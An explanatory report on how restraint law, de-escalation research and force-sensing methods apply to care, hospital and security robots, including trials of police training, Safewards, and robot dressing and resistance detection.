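England's 2021 guidance said that recorded use of force in mental health units was at an all-time high. Better recording and more patients accounted for part of the rise. The guidance also said that staff often used force disproportionately on Black and minority ethnic patients, women and girls, and people with autism or a learning disability. If a robot logged only forces and times, the hospital would have to link those logs to patients' records to check whether the robot used force disproportionately on the same groups.

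Deaths are rarer and harder to count. In 1998 the *Hartford Courant*, a Connecticut newspaper, confirmed 142 deaths connected with restraint or seclusion in the United States over ten years, and its articles helped bring about the federal rules. Hospitals must now generally report any death during restraint or within 24 hours afterwards to CMS by the end of the next business day. They must also report a death that occurs within a week after restraint if the restraint may reasonably be assumed to have contributed to it, for example by chest compression, restricted breathing or asphyxiation. A robot that overwrote its logs after three days could destroy evidence about such a death.

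Holding someone face down is especially dangerous. Weight on the back makes it hard for the chest and belly to expand. As the person runs short of air, they struggle harder, and staff may take the struggling for resistance and press down more. Researchers disagree about how much the position by itself contributes to deaths, since exertion, drugs and heart disease often play a part too. Even so, avoiding face-down holds is a small burden compared with a death.

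Under English guidance, staff must never cover a patient's mouth or nose, or press on the neck, rib cage or abdomen. They must not plan or intend to hold anyone face down, on a bed or on the floor, without a compelling reason. If someone ends up face down by accident, staff should let go or turn the person over as soon as possible. Minnesota's 2013 law on services for people with disabilities banned face-down restraint outright and forbade staff to restrain someone for refusing a service.

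A robot could make the cycle of struggling and pressing worse. A common kind of controller is designed to hold an arm in a fixed position, so the harder a person pushes against the arm, the harder it pushes back. That is the wrong response to someone who is struggling to breathe. Whatever numerical limits on contact engineers choose, a robot should never press harder because the person under it is struggling, and it should get off if it is on someone's chest or back.

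The English guidance also bans holds in which the patient's own movement causes pain, except for an immediate rescue when life is in danger. A nurse in England may not use a wrist lock on someone who merely tenses up, although police in Washington may. The ban probably excludes most rigid grippers. A steel gripper that holds a wrist without squeezing it will still hurt a person who twists, so it would have to give way or open.

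### Whether a robot's arm is a hand or a device

Nobody wrote these definitions with robots in mind, so how they apply to robots is open to interpretation. American hospital rules count both a "manual method" and a "mechanical device" as restraint, so classing a robot's arm as one or the other doesn't change the result. The nursing home guidance defines a manual method as using "body contact", which suggests a human body. A robot's arm therefore fits more naturally under device or equipment, which also counts as restraint.

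The difference does matter in American psychiatric residential facilities for people under 21. eCFR's *Condition of Participation for the Use of Restraint or Seclusion* (2001) defines "personal restraint" as physical force without any device. The definition excludes briefly holding a young person to comfort them and taking their hand to escort them safely. A robot is a device, so it apparently cannot use these exceptions. A robot leading a child by the hand would be a mechanical restraint if she could not easily pull free, although a nurse leading her the same way would not be restraining her.

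England's Act defines physical restraint as physical contact intended to restrict a patient's movement, and mechanical restraint as the use of a device intended to restrict movement for the primary purpose of behavioural control. A robot that pins an agitated patient's arms would probably be a mechanical restraint, which can never count as negligible. A robot that steadies an arm to put on a sleeve is not mainly controlling behaviour, but it might count as physical restraint if "physical contact" includes contact through a machine, which the Act leaves unclear.

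A hospital may also be unsure whether it must record the robot's force, because the duty covers force by "staff" and the Act defines staff as people. If a nurse orders the robot to hold someone, the force is plausibly hers. If the robot acts by itself, a lawyer could argue that no staff member used force, so the hospital need not record it. That reading would defeat the purpose of the Act, and a court might well reject it, but a hospital can avoid the dispute by recording the force under the name of whoever put the robot to work.

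For nursing homes, whether the resident can remove the restraint is a more useful test than whether a hand or a device applies it. CMS asks whether she can remove it intentionally, in the same manner as staff applied it, given her physical and mental condition. A release button on the robot's back would fail this test for almost everyone, and a spoken command would fail it for a resident who can no longer find the words. A gripper that opens when she pulls away would come closest to passing.

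The American nursing home guidance, like the guidance for English schools, covers restraint without touch. One example is a chair so close to a wall that the resident cannot get up. A robot parked in front of her armchair would have the same effect. An alarm that sounds when she moves is also a restraint if she stays still for fear of setting it off. English training standards treat constantly telling a person not to do something as a form of psychological restraint. A robot could say "please sit down" every time she stood up, all day, whereas a carer would eventually tire of it. Designers need to limit the repetitions, and staff need to distinguish such pressure from de-escalation, which researchers have tested in trials on hospital wards.

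### Whether a program is a standing order

American hospital rules forbid standing orders and "as needed" orders for restraint. A standing order authorises restraint in advance for anyone who meets some condition. An "as needed" order names a patient but lets staff decide later when to restrain them. Programming a robot to hold any patient who tries to leave a ward is much like issuing a standing order, and a nurse who ticks a box marked "hold if agitated" in one patient's settings has come very close to writing an "as needed" order.

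CMS permits written protocols for applying and monitoring a restraint, and a program could be a protocol in executable form. This is the best argument for letting software authorize restraint. But CMS also insisted that a protocol cannot replace a practitioner's order for each episode, because restraint should be an exception and not a routine response to some behaviour. On that reading, a human must decide whether the robot restrains someone, though software may control how it does so.

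In an emergency, a hospital's procedures may specify who can start a restraint before the order arrives, and a hospital might try to include a robot on that list. This would stretch the text, because CMS was writing about nurses and other staff. If a hospital did it anyway, the robot should alert a practitioner as soon as it takes hold of the patient, and release the patient safely if no order comes within a short time.

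*Minnesota Statutes 245D.061* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2023) requires services to report each emergency manual restraint separately, and includes a provision for staff who try to release the person once the imminent risk seems to have passed. A robot might let go and take hold again ten times in a minute. A designer should treat each new hold as a separate decision that needs its own reason, since otherwise one order could cover repeated holds all afternoon.

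Supervision requirements are a firmer obstacle to robots that restrain people by themselves. The one-hour examination in hospitals must be face to face. In the facilities for under-21s, trained clinical staff must be physically present throughout any restraint, so a robot could at most assist them. Hospitals have more freedom, but if they restrain and seclude a violent patient at the same time, a trained person must watch continually, either face to face or from close by with both video and audio. Seclusion means confining a patient "alone" in a room, and a patient held by a robot behind a locked door may count as alone. It is safer to assume that she does, in which case the rule on simultaneous restraint and seclusion would apply.

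## Calming the person first: what trials of de-escalation show

Under both police policies and hospital rules, staff should try milder means before force when they can, which in practice mostly means standing back, talking and waiting. Trials tentatively suggest that training people in these methods reduces force and injuries. There is much less evidence about which method produces the effect, and hardly anyone has tested a robot with a person who was truly angry or frightened.

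### What de-escalation consists of

Suppose a man in a hospital waiting room is shouting that nobody will tell him where his wife is. A trained nurse would approach slowly, stop well out of arm's reach and leave him a clear way to the door. She would ask her colleagues to keep quiet, because several people giving instructions at once add to the confusion. She would tell him her name, ask what had happened and listen to the answer. Then she would agree with whatever she honestly could, tell him briefly what she would like him to do, and offer a choice, such as waiting by the desk or in a quieter room.

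*Considerations for Developing Robot-Assisted Crisis De-Escalation Practices* (2023), a review by psychologists and engineers at two Canadian universities, quotes a group of emergency psychiatrists who describe de-escalation as a loop in which the clinician listens, finds something to agree with, makes a request and then listens again. The clinician may have to repeat the request a dozen times before the patient hears it. The psychiatrists think the loop often works in less than five minutes.

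Nurses and psychiatrists broadly agree on what "de-escalation" covers, but police do not. *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026), a review for the Niskanen Center, an American policy institute, lists a dozen definitions. Some describe a result, such as a peaceful end to the encounter, and others describe what the officer does. The International Association of Chiefs of Police includes warnings and "command presence", an officer's air of authority. One scholarly definition includes physical force when necessary.

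Under the police chiefs' definition, a robot that loudly warned the man in the waiting room would be de-escalating, though a nurse would probably say it was making things worse. A buyer should therefore ask the manufacturer what the robot does in "de-escalation mode". A rule for a robot should list actions, such as stopping, backing away and lowering the volume, and should keep force out of the definition of de-escalation.

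### Trials with police officers

In the best-known police trial, 1,049 officers in Louisville, Kentucky, took a course called Integrating Communications, Assessment and Tactics (ICAT). The Police Executive Research Forum, an American police organisation, created it in 2016 for encounters with people who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. The course teaches officers to recognise a crisis, think through a decision, communicate and position themselves safely.

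Robin Engel and three colleagues used a "stepped-wedge" design, in which groups of officers take the training in random order and those still waiting serve as a comparison for those who have finished. After training, uses of force fell by 28% and injuries to members of the public by 26%. Injuries to officers fell by 36%, although critics had predicted that slower responses would get more officers hurt.

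The trial relied on officers' own reports of force, so the results could have improved even if the course had only made officers less willing to report a shove. The researchers did not measure whether trained officers used the techniques more often, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

Engel and Cherkauskas found eight studies, including Louisville's, that measured officers' behaviour in the field and had a strong enough design to be informative:

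| Place | Course | Officers trained | Use of force | Injuries to the public | Injuries to officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | ICAT | 1,049 | −28% | −26% | −36% |
| Indianapolis | ICAT | 1,563 | −20% | −25% | No clear change |
| Camden County, New Jersey | ICAT | 432 | −40% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chicago | Situational Decision-making | 2,070 | −23% | Not measured | −48% |
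| Tempe, Arizona | PATROL | 216 | No clear change | −58% | No clear change |
| Cincinnati | A local course based on ICAT | 893 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | Tact, Tactics and Trust | 451 | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Virginia Beach | Basic Skills of Influence | 294 | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |

Two of these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Camden's 40% comes from comparing the whole department with 36 others in New Jersey, but an analysis of individual officers found no significant effect on serious force. The city had also recently dissolved and replaced its police department, which could have changed much besides training. Chicago's 48% is based on days off work for any on-duty injury, including injuries unrelated to force.

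Only two of the six courses reduced force. Engel, who reviewed the studies, was the first author of three of them, but she reports the failure in Cincinnati as plainly as the success in Louisville. The Indianapolis result is puzzling because officers there took a shortened course without role-play, which trainers usually consider essential, and force still fell by a fifth.

*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), produced for the American Institutes for Research, pooled a wider set of 18 American studies of any reform meant to reduce police use of force or complaints. On average, force was 11% lower with the reform, but the margin of error ran from a 25% fall to a 5% rise, so the true average effect could be zero. The predicted effect of a similar programme elsewhere ranged from a 35% fall to a 22% rise.

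This is weak evidence against de-escalation in particular, because ten of the 18 studies were about body-worn cameras and only five were about training. Force and complaints fell by 31% in the two studies where participation was voluntary, while the ten studies where it was compulsory showed no clear change. With only two voluntary studies, the gap could be chance. If it is real, some officers take a course and then ignore it, a problem that robot designers do not have.

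All these trials measure how much force police use, which can fall without anyone becoming calmer. Officers decide how much force to use, and one who learns to wait ten minutes outside a bedroom door will use less even if the man inside stays as angry as before. This limitation matters more for robots than for police.

The pattern in the table suggests that the officers' own patience may have been the main cause of the reductions in force. ICAT and the Chicago course both teach officers to consider other explanations or options before they act. The courses from the firm Polis in Virginia Beach, Fayetteville and Tucson concentrate on social skills, and they did not reduce force. There are too few studies to be confident of this pattern, and Cincinnati's course failed although it was based on ICAT. If the pattern holds, it would help designers, because programming a robot to wait is far easier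 than making it persuasive.

Direct evidence that the techniques calm people is thinner. The 2023 review describes a study in Spokane, Washington, in which researchers watched police at work and found that people were calmer when officers used several of the tactics, such as listening, honesty and compromise. But the calm may have come first, since it is easier to listen to someone who is already calm. In Oklahoma City, supervisors reported some form of de-escalation in nearly 90% of more than 1,300 incidents in which officers used force. Those records leave out every encounter that ended without force, so they cannot show how often de-escalation works. Officers in the recorded incidents rarely backed off or left, and supervisors usually thought doing so would have been inappropriate. A robot could back off or leave much more freely.

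### Saint Paul's change of holds

Police in Saint Paul, Minnesota, changed what officers do when talking fails. They used to teach "pain compliance", which means pressing on sensitive points until the person obeys, but the method had a practical fault.

It made some people fight harder, according to Police1, and it often failed on people who were drunk, on drugs or in a mental health crisis. When it failed, officers tended to move on to punches, kicks and chemical spray.

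The department replaced pain compliance with leverage-based control, which teaches officers to work together and hold someone still using position and body weight. They also learn not to rush in unless someone is in imminent danger. *From pain compliance to leverage-based control* (Huff, Zauhar and Agniel, 2024) evaluated the 120-hour course. *Evidence Across Multiple Agencies*, a summary by the training company Storm Training Group, says the data cover 2,845 incidents over six years. It reports that injuries fell by 55% among the public and 40% among officers, and that officers used Tasers 39% less, while recording 29% more aggressive behaviour.

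These are large changes, but they come from a single department, and other things may have changed there over six years. Sean Zauhar, who co-wrote the evaluation, also helped develop the course, and the company has an interest in making such training look good. The course taught holds, teamwork and communication together, so we can't tell from these results how much the new holds contributed. *Reducing Force, Reducing Injuries*, a brief from the police chiefs' association (IACP), credits the combination.

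A robot should not copy the holds, because they depend on several officers who can feel a person's breathing and shift their own weight. But the reason to stop using pain still applies, because someone whose wrist hurts in a gripper may also pull harder.

### What psychiatric wards have learned

Nurses have practised de-escalation for much longer than police, but rigorous trials are scarce in nursing too. In 2020, Engel's team found 64 evaluations of de-escalation training across all professions, mostly in nursing and psychiatry and none in policing. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, applies a stricter standard. Its 2017 review found no randomised trials of de-escalation for people with aggression caused by psychosis. Its 2018 review of aggression with other causes found one, a trial of training for staff who cared for 306 people with dementia in French nursing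 homes. That trial measured agitated behaviour but none of the outcomes the reviewers had chosen in advance.

The strongest evidence from hospital wards concerns Safewards, a British programme that tries to prevent confrontations from starting. Its ten measures include softer ways of refusing a request, help for patients who have just had bad news, and short profiles that help staff and patients get to know each other. Only some, such as advice on talking someone down, apply once a patient is angry.

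In a randomised trial published in 2015, Len Bowers and colleagues tested Safewards on 31 wards at 15 English hospitals. The comparison wards got a programme to improve staff's physical health. Relative to those wards, conflict (such as aggression, self-harm and absconding) fell by 15% on the Safewards wards, and containment (including restraint, seclusion and extra sedation) fell by 26%. The nurses who ran the programme also recorded the incidents, so some of the difference may reflect how they filled in the forms. In a later trial in Victoria, Australia, seclusion fell by about a third over a year on 13 Safewards wards, but those wards were not chosen at random.

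The lesson for a robot on a ward is to avoid starting arguments. Many confrontations begin when someone refuses a patient's request or tells him to do something. A robot that brings medicines could tell patients when the doctor is expected and pass requests on to a nurse instead of refusing them. If it has to refuse, it should give the reason and say who can change the decision.

### Robots with distressed children

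The 2023 review set out what a robot would need in order to de-escalate a crisis. It surveyed the literature and proposed a model but included no experiment, and it stated that nobody had yet attempted robot-led de-escalation.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe a robot called RESET that worked by itself for a month in a school's de-escalation room. Ramnauth's *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Therapy* places the work in New York City's public schools. The students were in kindergarten to fifth grade, roughly five to eleven years old, and some had autism, attention-deficit disorders or post-traumatic stress.

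An adult brought an overwhelmed child to the room, and the robot offered small talk, breathing exercises, drawing or storytelling. Most of its content came from templates, so the software mainly had to decide when to speak. One layer kept each activity within its limits. A second checked for long silences, repeated refusals and fixation on one subject, and decided whether to start an activity, switch to another or stay quiet. If a child kept refusing to answer, the robot stopped prompting.

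Ramnauth and colleagues found that the usual aims of a chatbot are wrong for calming a child. A language model tends to give full answers and ask follow-up questions, and both put more demands on a child who can barely think. Shorter sentences, fewer questions and silence were often better. Even a suitable reply could seem dismissive if it came late. Sometimes the robot had to interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject, though this would normally be rude.

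This trial is the closest anyone has come to testing real de-escalation, because the children's distress was genuine. But the paper describes the software's design and leaves the results to an earlier publication. It supports the claim that a robot can operate in such a room for a month, but does not report whether children calmed down faster. The robot also had two advantages that a patrol robot telling a drunk man to leave a station lacks: an adult had already taken the child away from whatever caused the upset, and the robot did not need the child to do anything.

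Other work aims to help people who are tense but still in control of themselves. *Tactile Comfort* (2025) reports two studies which suggest that a pocket-sized robot could help children relax. Smit (2026), in *LLM-based Social Robot for Pleasant Supervised Visit in Security Waiting Rooms*, designed a robot for places such as courthouses and prisons, where waiting visitors are often anxious. Judging by Safewards, helping people before a crisis may be more promising than helping them in the middle of a fight.

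### A robot against a gunman

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) tested robots that confront a person instead of calming him. The 150 participants, men from a university with an average age of 23.5, each wore a headset and spent five minutes in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, trying to shoot as many simulated people as possible. In four of the five groups, robots tried to obstruct the shooter. They either followed him at five metres or raced to where software predicted he would be, and some also used a siren, flashing lights or smoke.

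Without a robot, the men shot an average of 35.2 people. They shot 18.8, or 47% fewer, when robots rushed at them with lights, a siren and smoke. Most of the benefit came from the smoke. When robots rushed at them without any distraction, the men shot 32.1 people, and adding lights and a siren reduced that only to 29.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The rushing itself also had no statistically clear effect on the number of victims, although the men looked at the robot about three times as much when it rushed at them.

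The result suggests that blocking a gunman's view is more useful than startling him, which matters for the school drones already in service because they begin with a siren. But the simulation favoured the robots by giving them perfect sensors and constant knowledge of the gunman's location. It did not test whether smoke would slow people trying to escape him. McClurg also describes the group without a robot in one place as part of the randomised sample and in another as coming from an earlier study. If it came from the earlier study, the 47% figure is less reliable.

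The experiment provides no evidence about de-escalation, because participants were told to shoot as many people as they could. They had no grievance to talk about and no reason to surrender. McClurg argues that the role-play is realistic in other ways, since earlier participants resembled real attackers in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. That may be true of how they moved and aimed, but it doesn't show how a suicidal teenager would respond if a machine spoke to him.

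### Whether people obey a robot

A security robot more often has to ask someone to leave, stop or show a pass. McClurg summarises experiments on whether people do what robots tell them, and the results conflict. Agrawal and Williams studied a robot security guard and found that people complied more often when they perceived it as more human-like. Several other experiments varied how human a robot looked and found no significant effect on compliance. One team found that people complied more with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, while another found that they complied more with a robot that did not act as an authority.

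Cormier and colleagues gave volunteers a tedious computer task and had either a human or a small humanoid robot urge them to continue. Participants protested more to the robot, and fewer than half continued to the end for it, compared with 86% for the human. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply when a robot handed out the punishments. Those people may not have accepted that the robot had any right to punish.

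These volunteers were sober, had agreed to take part and lost only some time by obeying. A trespasser who needs a warm place to sleep has much more to lose. If calm volunteers argue with a robot, designers should expect many people to ignore its orders, and should not treat that as defiance. It is best to think of a robot's order as information about what will happen next, such as "The station closes in ten minutes, and a guard is coming to lock the doors." People may act on that information whether or not they respect the robot.

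### When someone hits the robot

The most natural evidence about attacks on robots comes from children. Dražen Brščić and several colleagues studied a robot in a Japanese shopping centre and reported in 2015 that children persistently blocked its path, and that some insulted, kicked or punched it. They built a statistical model of when this was likely to happen and programmed the robot to leave before it did. In the shopping centre, children abused the robot less when it left early.

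The children were members of the public and nobody had told them to misbehave, so this evidence is more realistic than most laboratory work. But they were mostly playing, whereas an adult who punches a robot because he thinks it is spying on him may follow it when it retreats. Leaving early is still a sound first response, because it is little trouble for the owner and removes the target.

Researchers have also tried giving robots sad or pained reactions to abuse, and in some experiments this made bystanders more willing to step in. This is risky in a real confrontation because it could draw an untrained passer-by into a fight with a violent man to protect a robot.

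### How far acted anger is from a crisis

Ethics committees rightly forbid researchers from terrifying people or provoking them to violence, so most experiments use calm volunteers or actors. Participants in McClurg's study could stop at any time and still be paid, and seven stopped because of emotional discomfort. Someone in a psychotic episode, or a resident who believes a stranger is undressing her, cannot end the experience by taking off a headset. Fear, alcohol and pain also change how much a person hears, how close they will let anyone come and whether they can follow a two-part instruction.

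This limits what laboratory results can establish, but they can still help rule out poor designs. If relaxed volunteers find a robot's voice threatening or cannot understand its request, it is unlikely to do better with someone in distress. A favorable response shows only that the robot may be worth testing further. The next step could be a trial with mildly upset people, supervised by a trained person in the room who can send the robot away.

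### What a machine can do well

A robot's clearest advantage is patience. It doesn't get angry when insulted, and it can repeat a request a dozen times in the same tone, which a human guard near the end of a shift often can't do. The emergency psychiatrists' loop requires this kind of repetition, but endless prompting can itself amount to restraint, so the robot should be quiet for a while after two or three unanswered requests.

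A robot can also keep its distance more easily than a police officer, who may stand his ground out of pride or to protect himself. When nobody else is at risk, a robot can give way to anyone. The 2023 review cites a study in which people preferred robots that moved at about one metre per second, slightly slower than a walk, and suggests that an agitated person may need an even slower speed. It also describes an experiment in which women wanted more distance from a robot when it turned its head towards their faces, while men wanted less. No single distance will suit everyone, so the robot should start far away and let the person come closer.

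Several other useful habits need only simple programming:

- If a human is already talking to the person, the robot stays silent, and so do any other robots nearby.
- It turns off sirens, flashing lights and spoken advertisements.
- It puts its words on a screen as well as saying them, for people who cannot hear or take in speech.
- It never stands between the person and the exit.

How well a robot can listen is harder to judge. Language models in 2026 can follow a rambling complaint and reply sympathetically, so the review's doubts about conversation are partly out of date. It is less clear whether an angry man will accept sympathy from a machine. "I'd be angry too" is false when a robot says it, and he may well notice. The robot can still restate his complaint without claiming to share his anger, for example by saying, "You've been waiting three hours and nobody has told you where she is."

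Compromise usually needs a person, because a robot can offer only what someone has authorised. A nurse can decide to let the man see his wife outside visiting hours. If a robot promises to "see what can be done" and then does nothing, he will be angrier, with good reason. The robot's owner could give it a short list of things it may offer, such as water, a chair, a phone call or a conversation with a named member of staff.

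A robot may also need a human to work out why someone is angry. The review describes a training model with four motives, each calling for a different response: fear, frustration, manipulation and intimidation. A frightened person needs the responder to seem less threatening, while someone who is using threats to get his way should hear clearly what the consequences will be. Nobody has properly tested the model, but it shows how a wrong guess could do harm, since listing consequences to a frightened person is likely to frighten him more. Unless a human decides otherwise, a robot should assume that the person is afraid, because the likely harm if it is wrong is only that it will be too gentle with a bully for a few minutes.

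According to the review, de-escalation probably cannot be written as fixed rules, such as moving back one metre if a person's voice becomes 25% louder. The review suggests that robots learn from data instead, perhaps by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. However, practising on people in crisis would be unethical, and simulated people will be only as realistic as the recordings behind them. A workable compromise is to let a trained model choose the words, while fixed rules control how close the robot comes, how loudly it speaks and when it must stop.

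For now, it may be best for a human to do the talking, using the robot to keep a distance. The deputies in Tulsa did this when they talked to an armed man through a drone, so that he heard a person who could make decisions.

### When the robot is the provocation

Human responders sometimes find that they themselves are upsetting the person. For example, a patient may hate the nurse who gave him an injection yesterday, so she leaves and a colleague takes over. A robot can upset more people, and for more reasons. It may be filming someone who believes he is under surveillance, or blocking the way of someone who wants to go home.

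Some signs that the robot is upsetting the person are obvious, such as shouting at it, hitting it or telling it to go away. Others appear only in the timing, such as when the person becomes more agitated each time the robot approaches or speaks. When the cause is unclear, the robot can test this by stopping what it is doing, backing off several metres and going quiet. If the person settles, the robot was at least part of the problem and should stay away. If nothing changes, little has been lost by backing off.

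A robot should leave when a person asks it to, without applying any test. The two main exceptions are a robot supporting someone's weight, which has to complete a safe release first, and a robot protecting a third person, which may have to stay until help arrives. A police department might add a third exception for a suspect it must keep in sight, but a robot can usually keep watching from well beyond talking distance.

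Withdrawal without a call for help could leave a distressed person alone, so the robot should alert someone as it backs away. In many cases it should call before that. Human help takes minutes to arrive, and a robot that calls only after its own efforts have failed wastes the period in which talking is most likely to work. It should call at once if the person:

- asks for a human;
- talks about suicide or is hurting themselves;
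- has a weapon, or is within reach of someone they are threatening;
- seems ill or injured, or doesn't respond at all.

The robot should also call for help if it cannot understand what the person is saying, whatever the reason. An owner with nobody to answer these calls should not use a robot for de-escalation. For example, a care home with one carer at night would do better to leave dressing and washing until morning than to let a robot start an argument that nobody is free to settle.

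While it waits, the robot can truthfully tell the person who is coming and roughly when, and then be quiet. According to the 2023 review, stress hormones may stay high for some time after a crisis and anger can easily return, so the robot should not come back with the cardigan five minutes after a resident stops crying. A human should first talk with the person about what happened and decide whether the robot may try again that day.

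## Recognising resistance

A rule that a robot must stop when a resident pulls away is useful only if the robot can detect that she is pulling away. Software has to infer from force, movement, images and sound whether someone is refusing, because no sensor measures resistance directly.

*Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) lists the steps for interpreting physical contact. The software detects contact, determines whether it was intentional, locates it on the robot, and distinguishes a human from an object. If a human touched the robot on purpose, the software may then try to infer what that person wants. It can recognise refusal only at this last step, which is also the hardest.

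### Measuring a push

Many robot arms have torque sensors, which measure the turning force at each joint. Some also have a soft skin that measures pressure, or a force sensor at the wrist or base.

Joint sensors are easy to protect because they sit inside the arm, but they give incomplete information about a touch. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a two-joint arm that moves in a plane. A touch on the arm has three unknowns, its position and two components of force, but the joints supply only two measurements. A force sensor at the base supplies the rest. Joint sensors also miss a squeeze, because equal pushes from opposite sides cancel out. If a frightened resident grips the robot's forearm, a touch-sensitive skin might be the only sensor that detects it.

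Robots commonly estimate outside force by comparing how an arm moved with how it should have moved. For example, the motor of a robot's one-hinged arm might apply 2 newton-metres of torque beyond what it needs to overcome gravity and friction. After a tenth of a second, the arm's angular momentum should have grown by 0.2 units. If it has grown by only 0.1, something has pushed back with an average of 1 newton-metre. If the push came half a metre from the hinge, its force was 2 newtons, about the weight of a large apple.

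The momentum observer makes this comparison continuously for all the joints at once. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

r(t) = K × ( p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ ( τ − g(q) + C(q, v)ᵀv + r ) ds )

Here r is the estimated outside torque at each joint, q are the joint angles and v are their speeds. The momentum p equals M(q)v, where M describes how the arm's mass is distributed. The integral adds up the motor torques τ, minus the torques g that hold the arm up against gravity, plus a correction C for how moving joints affect one another. The designer chooses K.

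If the model of the arm is exact, the formula reduces to dr/dt = K(τₑ − r), where τₑ is the true outside torque. The estimate r therefore follows this torque with a short lag. With K at 20 per second, it reaches 63% of a sudden push after 0.05 seconds and 95% after 0.15 seconds. A larger K makes the estimate faster but noisier. The method does not require measuring acceleration, which is hard to do without noise.

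The observer also shows roughly where the contact is. According to *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018), a push changes the estimates for the joints between the robot's base and the point of contact, while the estimates for joints beyond that point stay near zero.

Because no real model is exact, friction or the weight of a wet towel can make r differ from zero when nobody is touching the robot, so the software reports a contact only above some threshold. If the designer sets the threshold high to avoid false alarms, the robot may not detect a frail woman's pull. The threshold should therefore be low enough to detect resistance from the weakest people the robot will touch.

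### From force to conflict

*Resolving Conflicts During Human-Robot Co-Manipulation* (Al-Saadi, Hamad and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment on detecting disagreement from force. A person and a robot arm held opposite ends of a 2.5-kilogram box and moved it to a target. In some trials the researchers gave the person and the robot different targets, so they pulled in different directions or the person tried to stop early.

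A classifier made up of 100 decision trees distinguished harmony from the two kinds of conflict with 88.8% accuracy, using 30 measures of the forces and torques, such as how similar the two partners' forces were. When the classifier detected a conflict, the robot gave up its own plan and followed the person. Six volunteers then tried the system and used on average 31% less force than with a robot that kept to its own target, and 43% less than with one that always followed.

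The accuracy might be lower with strangers, because the test trials came from the same eight people who supplied the training data. The volunteers were also disagreeing, as instructed, about where to put a box, rather than refusing to be touched. But the robot gave way without first working out who was right, which is the appropriate response to conflict in care.

Al-Saadi and colleagues also found that opposing force by itself is a poor sign of conflict. Even when the partners agreed, the robot sometimes pushed against the direction of travel because each reacted late to the other. The software reduced brief errors by taking the most common answer from 20 successive predictions. Collecting those predictions would take about 0.16 seconds at the sensors' rate of 125 readings a second.

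Other work suggests that resistance is harder to classify than most touches. *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) combined touch and motion sensors, and its software recognised pulling, squeezing and pushing less well than other actions. These are the actions a person is most likely to use against a robot holding her.

Someone who resists passively may not push against the robot at all. *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026) describes software that distinguishes a human push from a load the robot is carrying, with over 90% accuracy even when one of its sensors is blocked. The software then adjusts the arm to support the load. A person who goes limp in protest registers on the force sensors as a load, so a robot with this software might lift harder.

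### Cameras and speech

Cameras can detect cues that force sensors miss, such as a turned head or a raised hand. *Hierarchical Intention-Aware Expressive Motion Generation for Humanoid Robots* (2025) used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to sort people's behaviour into categories including greeting, defensive, ambiguous and aggressive. The model was most accurate for greetings and aggression, and the robot responded cautiously when the model's confidence was low. With several people in view, the model tended to focus on whoever was moving their upper body most, which in a fight could be the person waving for help.

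Many systems also discard signs of resistance too quickly. The system in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) decides from two-second video clips whether a person wants to interact, and keeps no information from one clip to the next. A resident who pushed the robot away ten seconds ago and now sits still would look willing. A care robot needs to store each refusal and keep it in force until a human clears it.

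A vision model should also be able to report that it cannot tell. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tests whether models can detect that a robot is already touching someone, and instructs them to leave the distance blank when they cannot estimate it reliably. A robot that is touching someone should treat a blank answer as a reason to slow down.

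Speech is the clearest evidence of resistance when the person can speak, and a spoken refusal should count even if no sensor registers a pull. In interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), every group except the residents wanted a robot to try encouragement before accepting a resident's refusal of a therapy session, though all the groups agreed that the resident should decide. Some encouragement seems reasonable for a therapy reminder, but a robot already holding someone's arm should stop before asking.

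### Robots that dress, wash and feed people

The care robots that researchers tested in 2025 sensed force, but their software mostly treated it as a snag, discomfort or movement to work around.

In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), Rafiq, James and colleagues set their robot's force limits after an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve onto seven healthy volunteers posing as stroke patients. The robot treated forces up to 15 newtons as normal and 15 to 35 as a possible snag. Above 35, it paused and sent the user a text message asking for help with the garment. In one recorded snag, it paused within five milliseconds of the force passing 35 newtons, but the force had taken more than seven seconds to rise from 15. A resident who pulled back steadily with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water, would not have triggered the pause.

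If the user could not free the garment, the robot could back off, change its path and try again. This worked for 20 of 23 serious snags. But if the "snag" were a woman holding her arm against her chest, the same program would repeatedly try to dress her. Users could type that they were in pain or wanted to stop, which many people with dementia could not do. Without these safeguards, though, forces reached 40 to 60 newtons and the user had to press the emergency stop in all three trials. The only two participants were healthy members of the research group.

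Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, built a robot to keep dressing people while they move their arms. Twelve volunteers reached for a pocket, scratched their heads or improvised movements while the robot pulled a sleeve up their arm. Over the 168 trials of the new method, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average, and volunteers generally found the force appropriate.

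Following a moving arm is useful for someone with a tremor, but it could also make it harder for a resident to refuse by moving their arm away. The robot in the study stopped if the force exceeded 18 newtons, if it made no progress for more than ten steps or if the volunteer asked. None of the volunteers was trying to refuse, so the study does not show whether those stops would be enough. A designer could keep the arm-tracking and add a separate refusal detector that can halt it.

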